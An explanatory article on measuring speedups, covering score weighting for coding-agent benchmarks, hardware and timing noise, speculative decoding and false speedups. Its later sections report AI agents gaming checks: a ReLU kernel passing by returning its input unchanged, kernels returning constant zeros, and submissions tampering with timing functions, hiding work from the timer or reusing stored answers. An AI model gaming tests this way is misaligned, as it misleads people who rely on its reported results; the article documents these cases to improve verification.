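An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and received the floor value on the last one would score 498/1,497, or 0.33. Beating the expert takes at most one unit per task off the denominator, so even very large speedups on the other tasks could not offset the loss.

The benchmark treats an incorrect patch as if the agent had left the code unchanged, so the ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. Failing a task that the expert made twice as fast adds 2 to the denominator, while failing one made 500× as fast adds 500. The expert's speedup therefore sets the weight of each failure, regardless of the task's importance.

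In each of the eight submissions, the worst ten tasks were 2% of the tasks but carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score weight. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 carried 33.6% of the weight. Matching the expert on that task would have raised its official score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

Chen and colleagues then raised the floor to 0.5. With that floor, a very bad task can add at most 2 to the denominator, one more than a task that matches the expert, so the largest penalty is about as big as the largest reward. Six of the eight ranks changed.

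| Model | Official score (rank) | Score with floor of 0.5 (rank) | Median ratio to expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 |
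| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 |

Hidden weights can understate a gain as well as overstate it. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks, but a reader who saw only its official score would conclude that it achieves about a sixth of an expert's speedup. The benchmark's paper, *SWE-fficiency* (2025), concluded that agents were well below expert performance. That may have been true of the agents it tested, but a low score under this rule isn't enough to show it without the results for individual tasks.

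The official rule is reasonable for someone who has to run every program, because the slow ones add the most to the total time. If all 498 programs took one second each with the expert's code, running them in sequence would take a little over eight minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6's code, the same sequence would take at least 53 minutes, because a few programs would still be very slow. The official score of 0.155 is the ratio of those two totals. This argument assumes that every program takes equally long with the expert's code, which nobody has checked against real use. Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the correct floor, and they accept that a heavy penalty suits some users.

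The two leaderboards disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs of submissions. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Scoring SWE-fficiency's results with GSO's rule reduces the disagreements to six, so the formulas explain some of the difference. But applying SWE-fficiency's rule to GSO's results increases them to 11. The tasks themselves evidently matter too. (All of these results were public by April 2026, and newer models have since appeared.)

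### Testing how much the weights matter

A sensitivity test recalculates the score under other reasonable weights to check whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose a rival to the team's rewritten engine has improvement ratios of 1.60, 1.60, 1.25 and 1.00 over the same baseline. With the team's weights, the rival scores 1.47, well below the rewritten engine's 2.21.

1. List every system's ratio on every metric. If one system is ahead on all of them, no weights can reverse that pair. Here the rewritten engine leads on time to first token and the rival leads on everything else, so the weights matter.
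2. Recalculate with equal weights and with weights for at least two real kinds of user. *EmbodiedGovBench* recommends at least three sets of weights and a note of any change in the ranking. The rewritten engine also wins with equal weights, 1.73 to 1.36, but with the overnight company's weights it loses, 1.30 to 1.38.
3. Leave out one metric at a time and scale up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. Without time to first token, the rewritten engine's score falls from 2.21 to 1.02. Leaving out any other metric raises it.
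4. Find the weight at which the order changes. If the other three metrics keep their relative weights, the rewritten engine leads as long as time to first token has more than about 13% of the total.
5. Repeat the test with another average. With a geometric mean, the order changes at about 25%.
6. Publish the range beside the headline, such as "121% with our weights, 30% to 121% across three kinds of user".

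The third step also works for tasks. Liu and colleagues recalculated their ranking of coding agents without the three tasks they had written themselves, and the order barely changed.

Small changes to the weights are a weak test of how much a score depends on them. *The Sentience Readiness Index* varied its two largest weights by five percentage points, and the rankings stayed almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, however, moved Italy from 24th to 29th. Moving five points from time to first token to memory would lower the invented engine's headline figure only from 121% to 105%. A reader who saw only that change would have little reason to expect that another reasonable user would get 30%.

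### Why some rankings barely move

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven language models run a simulated online clothing shop. Its score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (continuing to attend to the shop). The researchers also ranked the models with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and then by business results alone. The only change in the ranking was that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped fifth and sixth place.

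All seven models have perfect continuity scores, so continuity's 10% weight adds the same amount to every total and can't affect the ranking. Business results and reliability put the models in the same order except for the pair that swapped, so no positive weights could have changed the rest of the ranking.

The comparison with people is less secure. Human experts scored 0.708 and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700. The experts were more reliable (0.944 against 0.852) but slightly worse at business (0.599 against 0.614), so weights of 80%, 10% and 10% would put the model ahead. Which human attempts are counted matters even more. Three of the 33 human results replaced an earlier completed attempt, and using the earliest attempts instead lowers the experts' average to 0.656.

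*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found something similar. It had four models take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, and weighted completion at 15%, accuracy at 35% and human-like patterns of behaviour at 50%. Three other sets of weights, including one that counted only the behaviour, gave the same ranking, and one Qwen model's score stayed between 22.8 and 28.2 under all four sets. But when only the sessions with enough data to measure that behaviour were averaged, the Qwen model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 and it moved from last place to third.

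The Token Efficiency Index is much less stable. Wong and colleagues ranked their 39 organisations with equal weights, with the flattering weights described above, and with a modified version that compares each organisation with 500 random groups of 15 peers and averages the results. They compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Methods compared | Rank correlation |
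| --- | --- |
| Equal weights and flattering weights | 0.14 |
| Equal weights and the modified version | 0.54 |
| Flattering weights and the modified version | 0.77 |

One organisation came eighth with equal weights, 32nd with the flattering weights and eighth again with the modified version. Another went from 34th to second to tenth. An organisation can drop even with its own best weights, because the others get theirs too. This is a harsher test than the ones for StoreBench and CogArena, since the flattering and modified methods give every organisation its own weights. But the metrics also conflict. Organisations that reuse more of their input from the cache tend to do worse on the other two metrics, so the ranking depends on which strength the weights favour.

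A composite of conflicting metrics can also track each of them poorly. If two metrics have a correlation of ρ, an average that tracks both equally well correlates with each at √((1 + ρ)/2). In a subset of 188 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a reasoning test, which limits the average's correlation with each test to 0.42. Across the whole leaderboard, random weights changed the top model 38% of the time, and the model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

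The scale of a metric can matter more than its stated weight. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) re-scored 11 teams in a competition for industrial AI agents, varying both the weight between planning and execution and a multiplier on a third component. About a fifth of team pairs changed order on average, and the multiplier had a larger effect than the weight. The third component hardly counted when its multiplier was low and decided the ranking when it was high. The paper recommends putting all components on a common scale before weighting them and publishing results for a range of weights.

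Improvement ratios all have a baseline of 1, but their ranges differ. The invented engine's ratio for time to first token could reach 4.00 because the old engine was slow to start. The invented engine's throughput and latency also tend to trade off against each other, so a ranking of serving engines is more likely to behave like the Token Efficiency Index than like StoreBench.

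## Hardware, workload and measurement noise

The average and the weights only matter if the ratios they combine are sound. The hypothetical engine's throughput rose from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens per second. This 10% gain can be attributed to the engine only if the team changed nothing else between the two measurements. Moving to a slightly faster GPU could have produced the same gain.

### What has to match

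| Condition | How a difference can pass for an improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Chip model and number of chips | Better or additional hardware does the work |
| Numerical precision | Arithmetic with fewer bits runs faster, as with TF32 |
| Software versions | A newer driver, library or compiler speeds up one side only |
| Build and runtime settings | One side uses processor features or cores that the other leaves idle |
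| Batch size | Larger batches raise throughput by themselves |
| Input and output lengths | Shorter prompts and answers finish sooner |
| Power and clock settings | The chip runs at a higher clock speed during one of the tests |

Two chips of the same model can run at different speeds. *PRISM* (2025) timed the same matrix multiplication on more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs in production clusters and found differences of 1.64% to 14.04% between GPUs. The invented engine's 10% is within that range. *GEM* (2026), which covers chips from Amazon, AMD and NVIDIA, attributes such differences to manufacturing and to the way chips adjust their clock speed to stay within power and heat limits. The same chips stayed slowest and fastest as the batch size changed, so repeating a test many times on the same two GPUs won't remove the difference. The tester has to run both versions on one GPU, or swap the GPUs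 halfway through.

A single GPU's clock speed typically varies by 5% to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart, according to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026). The paper's tool fixes the clock at a speed the chip can sustain and uses the same speed for both versions of the code being compared. The variation can be much larger: in one session for *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of programming languages for GPUs, the clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If a tester had finished all runs of the old version before starting the new one, a calculation limited by clock speed could have appeared up to 1.8× as fast with no change to the code. The researchers avoided this by alternating between the versions and changing which one went first.

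Extra chips don't always help. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* compares one small desktop machine with two linked together. In the 2026 study, splitting every layer of a model across both machines raised throughput in all 78 comparisons. Giving each machine its own group of layers raised throughput in 60 comparisons and lowered it in six, and all six had fewer than four simultaneous requests. If a claimed speedup from new software also involved a second machine, a comparison on equal hardware would be needed to determine how much the software contributed.

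Readers often can't check whether the compared runs used the same software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey of 9,018 papers whose authors ran language models on their own hardware. Of the papers released without code, only about 36% named the serving engine used.

Output length is hard to keep equal because tiny rounding differences can change the text a model generates. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama model with eight simultaneous requests. Ordinary generation averaged 722 tokens per answer, and a method that should have produced the same text averaged 676. Timing whole answers would have shown a 7% speedup even if tokens arrived at the same rate, so the paper compared tokens per second.

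### The same source code at 0.29× and 2.12×

Build and runtime settings can matter more than the code. GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, is one of the 32 tasks in Accelerate Bench, the benchmark for coding agents. One agent changed only a configuration file and left the GROMACS source code as it was. Liu and colleagues then ran that source code under four combinations of two settings, AVX2 and the number of threads. AVX2 is a set of processor instructions that apply the same operation to several numbers at once, and the number of threads determines how many processor cores the program can use.

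| AVX2 | Threads | Running time | Speedup over the original setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 1 | 105.70 s | 0.289× |
| Off | 4 | 30.72 s | 0.992× |
| On | 1 | 43.31 s | 0.709× |
| On | 4 | 14.51 s | 2.123× |

All four runs gave correct results. The original setup had AVX2 off and four threads, so the 0.992× compares the program with itself. If a tester had used the slowest settings for the "old" program and the fastest for the "new" one, identical code would have looked 7.3× as fast.

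GROMACS is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues also applied a fixed recipe of standard settings to the other tasks where it was possible, and none reached a 1.25× speedup. On eight tasks, turning on the compiler's highest optimization level was enough to change the numerical output and fail the correctness checks. Settings therefore can't explain most of the speedups on this benchmark, but showing this required testing the settings separately.

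A bad default thread count can have a much larger effect. One agent's version of Palabos, a fluid simulator, took 11 minutes to run with the default number of threads and 1.5 seconds with four. The default was based on all 192 processors on the host machine, but the task could use only four cores.

Accurate measurements of the same code change can also differ depending on the rest of the code. In a quantum-circuit simulator, an agent postponed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. This gave a 1.01× speedup on its own, but 6.4× after another change allowed most of the work to run without those libraries.

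### How speculative decoding works

Batch size and workload can determine whether a technique helps at all, as in the well-studied case of speculative decoding. A language model normally produces one token per pass through its network. When the batch is small, the GPU spends most of each pass reading the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Speculative decoding uses that idle capacity to check several tokens in one pass, which then takes about as long as producing one.

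1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, for example three.
2. The large model processes all three in a single pass and calculates what it would have produced at each position.
3. The engine keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, and adds one token from the large model.
4. The small model drafts again from that point.

Each pass of the large model now yields between one and four tokens. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, the small model drafts k tokens at a time, and one pass of the small model takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the expected speedup is

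speedup = (1 − α^(k+1)) / ((1 − α)(kc + 1))

Suppose the acceptance rate α is 0.75 and the drafter proposes k = 3 tokens at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate c, the drafter's running time per token relative to the main model's, at about 0.125 for a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter drafter, which gives a speedup of 1.99×. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter, they estimate c at 0.375, and the speedup drops to 1.29×. The same method speeds up the smaller model much less because its drafter is slower relative to the main model.

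The formula assumes that checking the drafts takes no longer than producing one token. This assumption stops being true as the batch grows. With many requests in progress, the GPU's arithmetic circuits are already busy, so checking each rejected draft uses time that the GPU could have spent on other requests.

### Speedups that shrink with the batch

Many earlier papers measured speculative decoding with a batch size of 1, which is realistic for one person running a model at home but not for a busy service. In January 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested several versions on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in vLLM, a serving engine that companies use in production. One version, EAGLE, replaces the separate small model with a small add-on that drafts from the large model's internal calculations. On school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, EAGLE's speedup fell from 1.73× at a batch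 size of 1 to 1.21× at 128.

They also compared ways of drafting in another engine, SGLang. A drafter can propose a single sequence of three tokens or a branching tree of 21, which gives the large model more candidates to accept. On the mathematics problems with a Qwen model, the tree gave a larger speedup at a batch size of 1, 1.85× against 1.65×. At a batch size of 64, the tree was slower than ordinary generation on every workload tested, while the single sequence was still faster than ordinary generation. The large model accepted only about a tenth of the tree's tokens, so most of the checking was wasted. An operator relying on the batch-size-1 results would have chosen the slower method for a busy server.

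Speedup also depends on the text. The n-gram drafter, which uses very little compute, copies phrases that have already appeared in the prompt or the answer. It generally performed worse than the other methods, but it did well at editing code, where much of the output repeats the input. When the overlap was high, its speedup was up to 53% higher than EAGLE's, and drafting five tokens instead of three raised that to as much as 100%.

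Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, found a steeper decline for a programming agent that uses an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE, gave a speedup of over 2.5× when vLLM handled one request at a time. With the maximum batch size set above 32, it was slower than ordinary generation. Their explanation is that a drafted token saves time only if

(share accepted) × (time saved per accepted token) > (time to check a token)

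The large model rejected 53.3% of EAGLE-3's drafts. Drafting therefore stops saving time overall once checking a token takes more than about 47% of the time that an accepted token saves. Checking adds almost no time in small batches, but in large ones it takes nearly as long as producing a token.

Wang and colleagues were introducing a rival method, so they had a reason to look for conditions in which EAGLE-3 does badly. But Meta's *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) cites a similar decline for EAGLE in vLLM, from a speedup of 1.3× to 0.7× as the batch size rose from 2 to 48. Meta's engineers reported speedups of 1.4× to 2.0× at large batch sizes on their own heavily tuned system. The slowdown therefore depends on the software, the text and the share of drafts that the model accepts, which is probably why Liu, Yu and colleagues still saw a gain at a batch size of 128.

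A fair test compares both methods at the same batch size. Otherwise the speedup includes the benefit of batching, which ordinary generation gets as well. Le, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, did this in November 2026 with EAGLE-3.1, three models and one NVIDIA H200 GPU. These are some of its speedups over ordinary generation:

| Model and task | Batch of 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
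| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 2.05× | 1.68× | 1.62× | 1.26× | 1.12× |
| Llama 8B, chat | 2.03× | 1.71× | 1.71× | 1.50× | 1.41× |
| Qwen 8B, mathematics | 2.18× | 2.16× | 2.01× | 1.68× | 1.39× |
| Qwen 8B, chat | 1.71× | 1.72× | 1.71× | 1.35× | 1.11× |
| Gemma 12B, mathematics | 3.23× | 2.79× | 2.54× | 2.50× | 1.71× |
| Gemma 12B, chat | 1.94× | 1.92× | 1.83× | 1.71× | 1.50× |

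On Llama, the speedups for mathematics and chat are almost equal at a batch size of 1. At a batch size of 16, chat is 41% faster than ordinary generation, while mathematics is only 12% faster. On Qwen, chat ends up with the smaller gain.

Le and colleagues also proposed an improvement to EAGLE-3.1. Their method was faster in 41 of the 45 combinations of model, task and batch size they tried. In two of the four exceptions, the difference was under 2%, which could easily be noise. In the other two, it was 5% and 7%, both at batch sizes of 8 or more.

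### Timing a GPU

A program starts a GPU kernel by putting it in a queue, then carries on without waiting for it to finish. If the tester stops the clock at that point, the measurement covers only the queueing. A kernel that takes 2 milliseconds to run and 10 microseconds to queue will then look 200 times as fast as it is. The tester has to make the program wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock, or have the GPU record the kernel's start and finish times.

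*KernelBand* (2025) lists this as a common mistake in timing kernels, along with skipping the warm-up and failing to clear the cache. It uses a standard timing function that runs the kernel for 100 milliseconds without recording, then times it repeatedly for another 1,000 milliseconds and takes the median.

The warm-up is necessary because early runs are often slow for reasons unrelated to the kernel. The software may still be compiling code, and the GPU may not have reached its normal clock speed. Memory also has to warm up. In *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026), the time to read a matrix drifted by 43% over about a thousand measurements. Because the tests ran in order of matrix size, the drift looked like an effect of size. Running the tests in random order fixed this.

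Clearing the cache before each run keeps a kernel from looking faster than it would be in a real program. When a kernel runs 100 times on the same data, that data may already be in the GPU's fast cache, which wouldn't happen if the program had been doing other work between runs. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system for optimizing kernels on Intel GPUs, clears the cache by overwriting a 256-megabyte block of memory before each of its 200 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs.

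Careful testers can still get timings wrong. *What Irregularity Costs* waited for the GPU to finish but timed one kernel launch at a time. The CPU sometimes went to sleep during the wait and took about 130 microseconds to wake up, which made some runs of one version look 4× as slow. Timing several launches together and dividing the total by the number of launches removed the effect. Agarwal and colleagues used a timing loop that left the GPU idle between trials, which lowered its clock speed and led them to withdraw a speedup that later turned out to be real.

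Other programs on the same GPU also distort the timing. In the agent workload that *KREX* (2026) describes, the timed loop took only 0.22 seconds of a 2.6-second test, and compiling and checking took most of the rest. Only the timed loop requires exclusive use of the GPU, so other programs have to stay off it for only 0.22 seconds per test.

### A 3% gain with 2% noise

Suppose the team behind the invented engine makes another change, and throughput rises from 1,100 to 1,133 tokens per second, a gain of 3%. Repeated tests of either version have a standard deviation of 2%, so about two-thirds of the results fall within 2% of the average.

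Each measurement has a standard deviation of 2%, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8%. Two runs of the same engine would differ by at least 3% about 29% of the time, so one run of each version is very weak evidence.

Averaging n runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.8%/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that amount on either side of the measured gain. If the team repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gain.

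| Runs of each version | 95% confidence interval for a measured gain of 3% |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.5% to 8.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% to 5.5% |
| 10 | 1.2% to 4.8% |
| 30 | 2.0% to 4.0% |

With five runs of each version, the team can be fairly confident that the new version is faster, but not that it is 3% faster. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. The table is based on a known noise level of 2%. If the team has to estimate the noise from the same ten measurements, the interval widens to between 0.1% and 5.9%.

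The calculation works only if the runs are independent, and a thousand timings from one session usually aren't. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* reports three separate launches of the engine for each of 282 settings on desktop machines. Throughput typically varied by 0.4% between launches, but at seven settings it varied by more than 5%. At each of these seven, two launches agreed to within 0.4% and the other differed from them by 9% to 19%. The cause is unknown, though overheating seems unlikely because the slow launches used less power and weren't hotter. A tester who launched each version once could mistake one of these outliers for a double-digit gain, and taking more timings within the same launch would make the result look more precise without correcting it.

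Noise also has to be measured on both versions. On one Accelerate Bench task, repeated timings typically varied by 3.5% for the original program and by 34% for an agent's much faster version. A likely reason is that a delay of a few milliseconds is a larger share of a short run. A noise estimate from last month may also be out of date. The checklist for kernel developers in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) includes comparing each gain with the current noise on the same GPU.

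Timing a coding agent's programs again captures only part of the uncertainty in its score. Liu and colleagues rescored the same programs, and an agent's overall score typically moved by about 1.5 percentage points. When they had two agents redo all the tasks, the scores varied by 2.5 and 4.4 points, because an agent doesn't find the same optimizations every time.

### The same patches on four kinds of machine

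A gain can be much larger than the measurement noise on one machine and disappear on another. Chen and colleagues tested this by replaying 740 reference patches from GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf, three benchmarks for code-optimizing agents.

They rented four types of Google Cloud machine, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. Two had Intel processors and two had AMD processors, and Google had introduced them between 2019 and 2025. Every patch ran in three rounds on each type, which makes 12 replays. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the patch was faster than the original code, and whether it still met the rule that its own benchmark had used to admit the task:

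- **GSO:** every selected test must run at least 1.2× as fast, or 1.1× for some tasks with few tests.
- **SWE-Perf:** after 20 timings and the removal of outliers, a statistical test must support a gain of more than 5%.
- **SWE-fficiency:** the average time saved must be more than twice the standard deviation of the new running time.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
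| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Gave usable results in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the original code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median spread between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

SWE-Perf did worst, although its timings were the steadiest of the three. Its problem is that there was hardly any gain to detect. The typical change of −0.03% is tiny beside a spread of 1.41 percentage points, so whether such a patch looks faster or slower in a given replay is close to a coin toss. On GSO, the typical change is 14 times the spread. (SWE-Perf counts only the part of a gain that its statistical test supports, so the raw improvements may be somewhat larger than 0.03%.)

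SWE-Perf's designers admitted only tasks that had shown a gain above 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains faded because the benchmark times existing unit tests, which are written to check correctness and may barely run the code that the patch speeds up. Selection may also have contributed, since some tasks may have passed the threshold by luck.

GSO's 39 out of 102 is a good reason to doubt that its thresholds hold on every machine, but it is weak evidence against the patches themselves. On 91 tasks, the patches were faster than the original code in all 12 replays. Most of the tasks that failed the rule had a real speedup that fell short of the threshold on at least one test in at least one replay. Passing every replay is also difficult. A task with a 95% chance of passing each replay, independently of the others, would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

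### Carrying a gain to other machines

Keeping the hardware fixed makes a comparison fair, but it can't show whether the gain carries over to other machines. More runs on the same machine don't help, because they only narrow the confidence interval for that machine's result.

In the replay study, 561 of the 600 GSO and SWE-fficiency patches were faster in every replay, which is encouraging for large gains. But the machines all came from one provider, had the same number of virtual processors and used processors with the same basic instruction set. Even so, one GSO patch failed because it relied on an instruction that some of the processors didn't support. The study doesn't cover laptops, phones or GPUs.

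Some gains depend on the chip. The GROMACS speedup of 2.12× requires a processor with AVX2. For speculative decoding, the spare capacity depends on how much arithmetic a GPU can do in the time it takes to read from memory. Wang and colleagues found that on an NVIDIA A100, the time taken by the largest part of the model's work began to rise in proportion to batch size at a batch size of about 256. A GPU with a different balance between arithmetic and memory speed would reach that point at a different batch size, so an operator can't rely on measurements from different hardware to know when drafting stops speeding up generation.

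Fixing the clock speed has a similar drawback. It removes a source of noise, but the speed isn't fixed in normal use. If the new kernel draws more power than the old one, the GPU may run it at a lower clock speed, giving the user less than the measured speedup even on the same model of GPU.

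## Whether the faster version does the same work

A speedup compares two running times for the same work. If the new version skips some of the work or gets the wrong answer, the ratio of the two times isn't a speedup. Matching the hardware and repeating the timings won't reveal the problem, because a program that skips work can be fast on every run.

One false speedup can noticeably raise an average. Suppose 99 of 100 new programs run exactly as fast as the old ones, and the other has a false speedup of 374×. The arithmetic mean is (99 + 374)/100, or 4.73×, so the headline would be "373% faster". The geometric mean is the hundredth root of 374, or about 1.06×. That is much less misleading, but a false 6% gain is still large enough to publish. If five of the 100 programs had false speedups of 374×, the geometric mean would be 1.34×. The median would be 1× in both cases.

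### Testing with different inputs

The 374× comes from KernelBench, the test in which language models write faster replacements for PyTorch code. One of its Level 1 problems is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench drew its test inputs at random between 0 and 1, so none were negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which passed the correctness check and took almost no time.

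Zhang and colleagues caught this with tests hidden from the models that wrote the kernels. The researchers ran every kernel on four versions of the inputs.

| Inputs | Faults that the test can expose |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Basic errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Errors that grow with the size of the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Errors with numbers close to zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

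A kernel that failed any of the four tests counted as incorrect and was left out of the average. The negative inputs exposed the most faults, including one in the ReLU kernel, which returned negative numbers where the correct answer was zero.

The hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's Level 1 average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the ReLU kernel could account for over a third of that drop. Replacing it with a correct kernel about as fast as PyTorch would lower the average from 1.37× to roughly 1.29×. On 35 of the 250 problems, 26 of them at Level 1, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed KernelBench's own check but failed a hidden test.

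Some of the failures were ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. The formula is mathematically correct, but when the two values are large and nearly equal, the subtraction leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

The hidden tests also miss some faults. Two language models reviewed the code of 453 kernels that passed every test and ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and Zhang and colleagues judged four of those to be faulty. One of the four, with a speedup of 8.3×, paired a table of predictions with the wrong labels. Its output was an average over about a billion random values, so the right and wrong averages were nearly equal.

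The count of four faulty kernels may be too low. One reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged eight more on its own, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications whose errors happened to stay within the permitted range. Including them gives 12 faulty kernels, or 2.6%. The four versions of the inputs are also quite similar. If the original numbers are all positive, none of the versions mixes positive and negative numbers, although real data often does.

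A reader who can't see the code can sometimes rule out a claim from the hardware's limits. The ReLU test used about 1.6 billion numbers of 4 bytes each. Reading them all and writing the results moves 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200's memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second. For a kernel that does all this work to be 374× as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second, which is implausibly long for one of the simplest operations. In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues likewise calculate a hardware limit, and if a kernel beats it, they inspect both the kernel and the limit.

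### Correct answers that need no work

Zhang and colleagues dropped three Level 2 problems because their correct answer is always zero. GPT-5.5's kernels for these problems just returned zeros, with speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. No check of the output can catch this, because the zeros are correct. If the other 97 results in a set of 100 were all 1×, these three would raise the geometric mean to 1.14×.

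Zhang and colleagues kept three other problems on which the best models gained more than 10× by simplifying the algebra. They kept them because the answers still depend on the input, which seems the right criterion. Avoiding unnecessary arithmetic is a legitimate way to speed up a program, and KernelOPT gained its 88.63× on a diagonal matrix this way. The three dropped problems, by contrast, don't resemble anything a user would want to run.

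### What NVIDIA's checks rejected

Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA counted the faults in the kernels that their AI agents submitted while optimising the benchmark's 235 problems. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Type of fault | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interference with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
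| Work that the timer didn't record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reuse of a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Only the first type is mainly about accuracy. The others can produce correct output with a false time, so comparing outputs isn't enough to catch them. The benchmark also checks for changes to the timing functions and uses new random inputs in each correctness trial. Before each submission runs, a language model reads it, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline.

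The 14.5% describes one system of agents working on one benchmark and includes only the faults that the checks found, so it isn't an estimate of how many published speedups are false. But anyone who runs agents like these without similar checks should be especially suspicious of the best results, because choosing the fastest of many submissions favours the ones that skip work.

### Intel's compiler and one SPEC test

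A program can also do all the work and give the right answers, but use a method that speeds up little besides the test. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported that SPEC attached a warning in February 2024 to well over 2,000 results from its 2017 suite. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number above 2,600.

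SPEC (2023) lists, among its flagged results, a throughput score of 948 for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server with two Intel processors. The tester had used Intel's compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. SPEC ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up a single test, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC stopped publishing results that relied on this optimization but kept the existing ones in its database as a historical record.

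The score is a geometric mean of ten tests, so doubling the speed of one test multiplies it by 2^(1/10), an increase of about 7%. The HPE server scored 1,700 on xalancbmk. If it had scored half that, its overall score would have been about 884.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates that the optimization raised Intel's scores by a single-digit percentage. It compares the HPE server with a Dell server that had a slightly faster chip of nearly the same design and a newer compiler without the optimization. The Dell was faster on nine of the ten tests and slower only on xalancbmk. This is good evidence that the optimization mattered, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much, because the hardware differed too. Running one server with and without the optimization would measure the effect directly. The overall scores don't reveal the problem,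 because the Dell's is still higher, at 1,020 compared with 948 for the HPE server (SPEC, 2023).

In its rules for the 2017 suite, SPEC (2020) required optimizations to improve programs outside the suite, but acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to tell a general optimization from one aimed at the benchmark. The rules for CPU 2026 are more specific and ban "benchmark specials", methods so narrowly tuned to one of SPEC's tests that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world programs.

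One of SPEC's new criteria counts in a method's favour if the method speeds up part of at least one program outside the benchmark by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method to the median of ten without it. The threshold is low, since a method could make a SPEC test 50% faster and meet the criterion with a 2% gain elsewhere. Another criterion counts against a method if, for example, it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. When a method meets both criteria or neither, SPEC considers less formal evidence, such as whether the method works on very different kinds of code.

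### Lower precision and known input sizes

Lower precision was the most common fault in NVIDIA's count, but it is often a legitimate way to gain speed, depending on the problem. Lin and colleagues include 33 problems that use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, because the models behind those problems use them. They also let a kernel for a 32-bit problem calculate with fewer bits if its inputs and outputs keep the required format and its errors stay within tight limits. To set most of those limits, they ran the reference code repeatedly on random inputs, found how much error they had to allow, and added 25%.

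When a speedup comes from lower numerical precision, a fair report gives the precision of both versions and the resulting loss of quality. That loss is numerical error for a kernel and worse answers for a serving engine.

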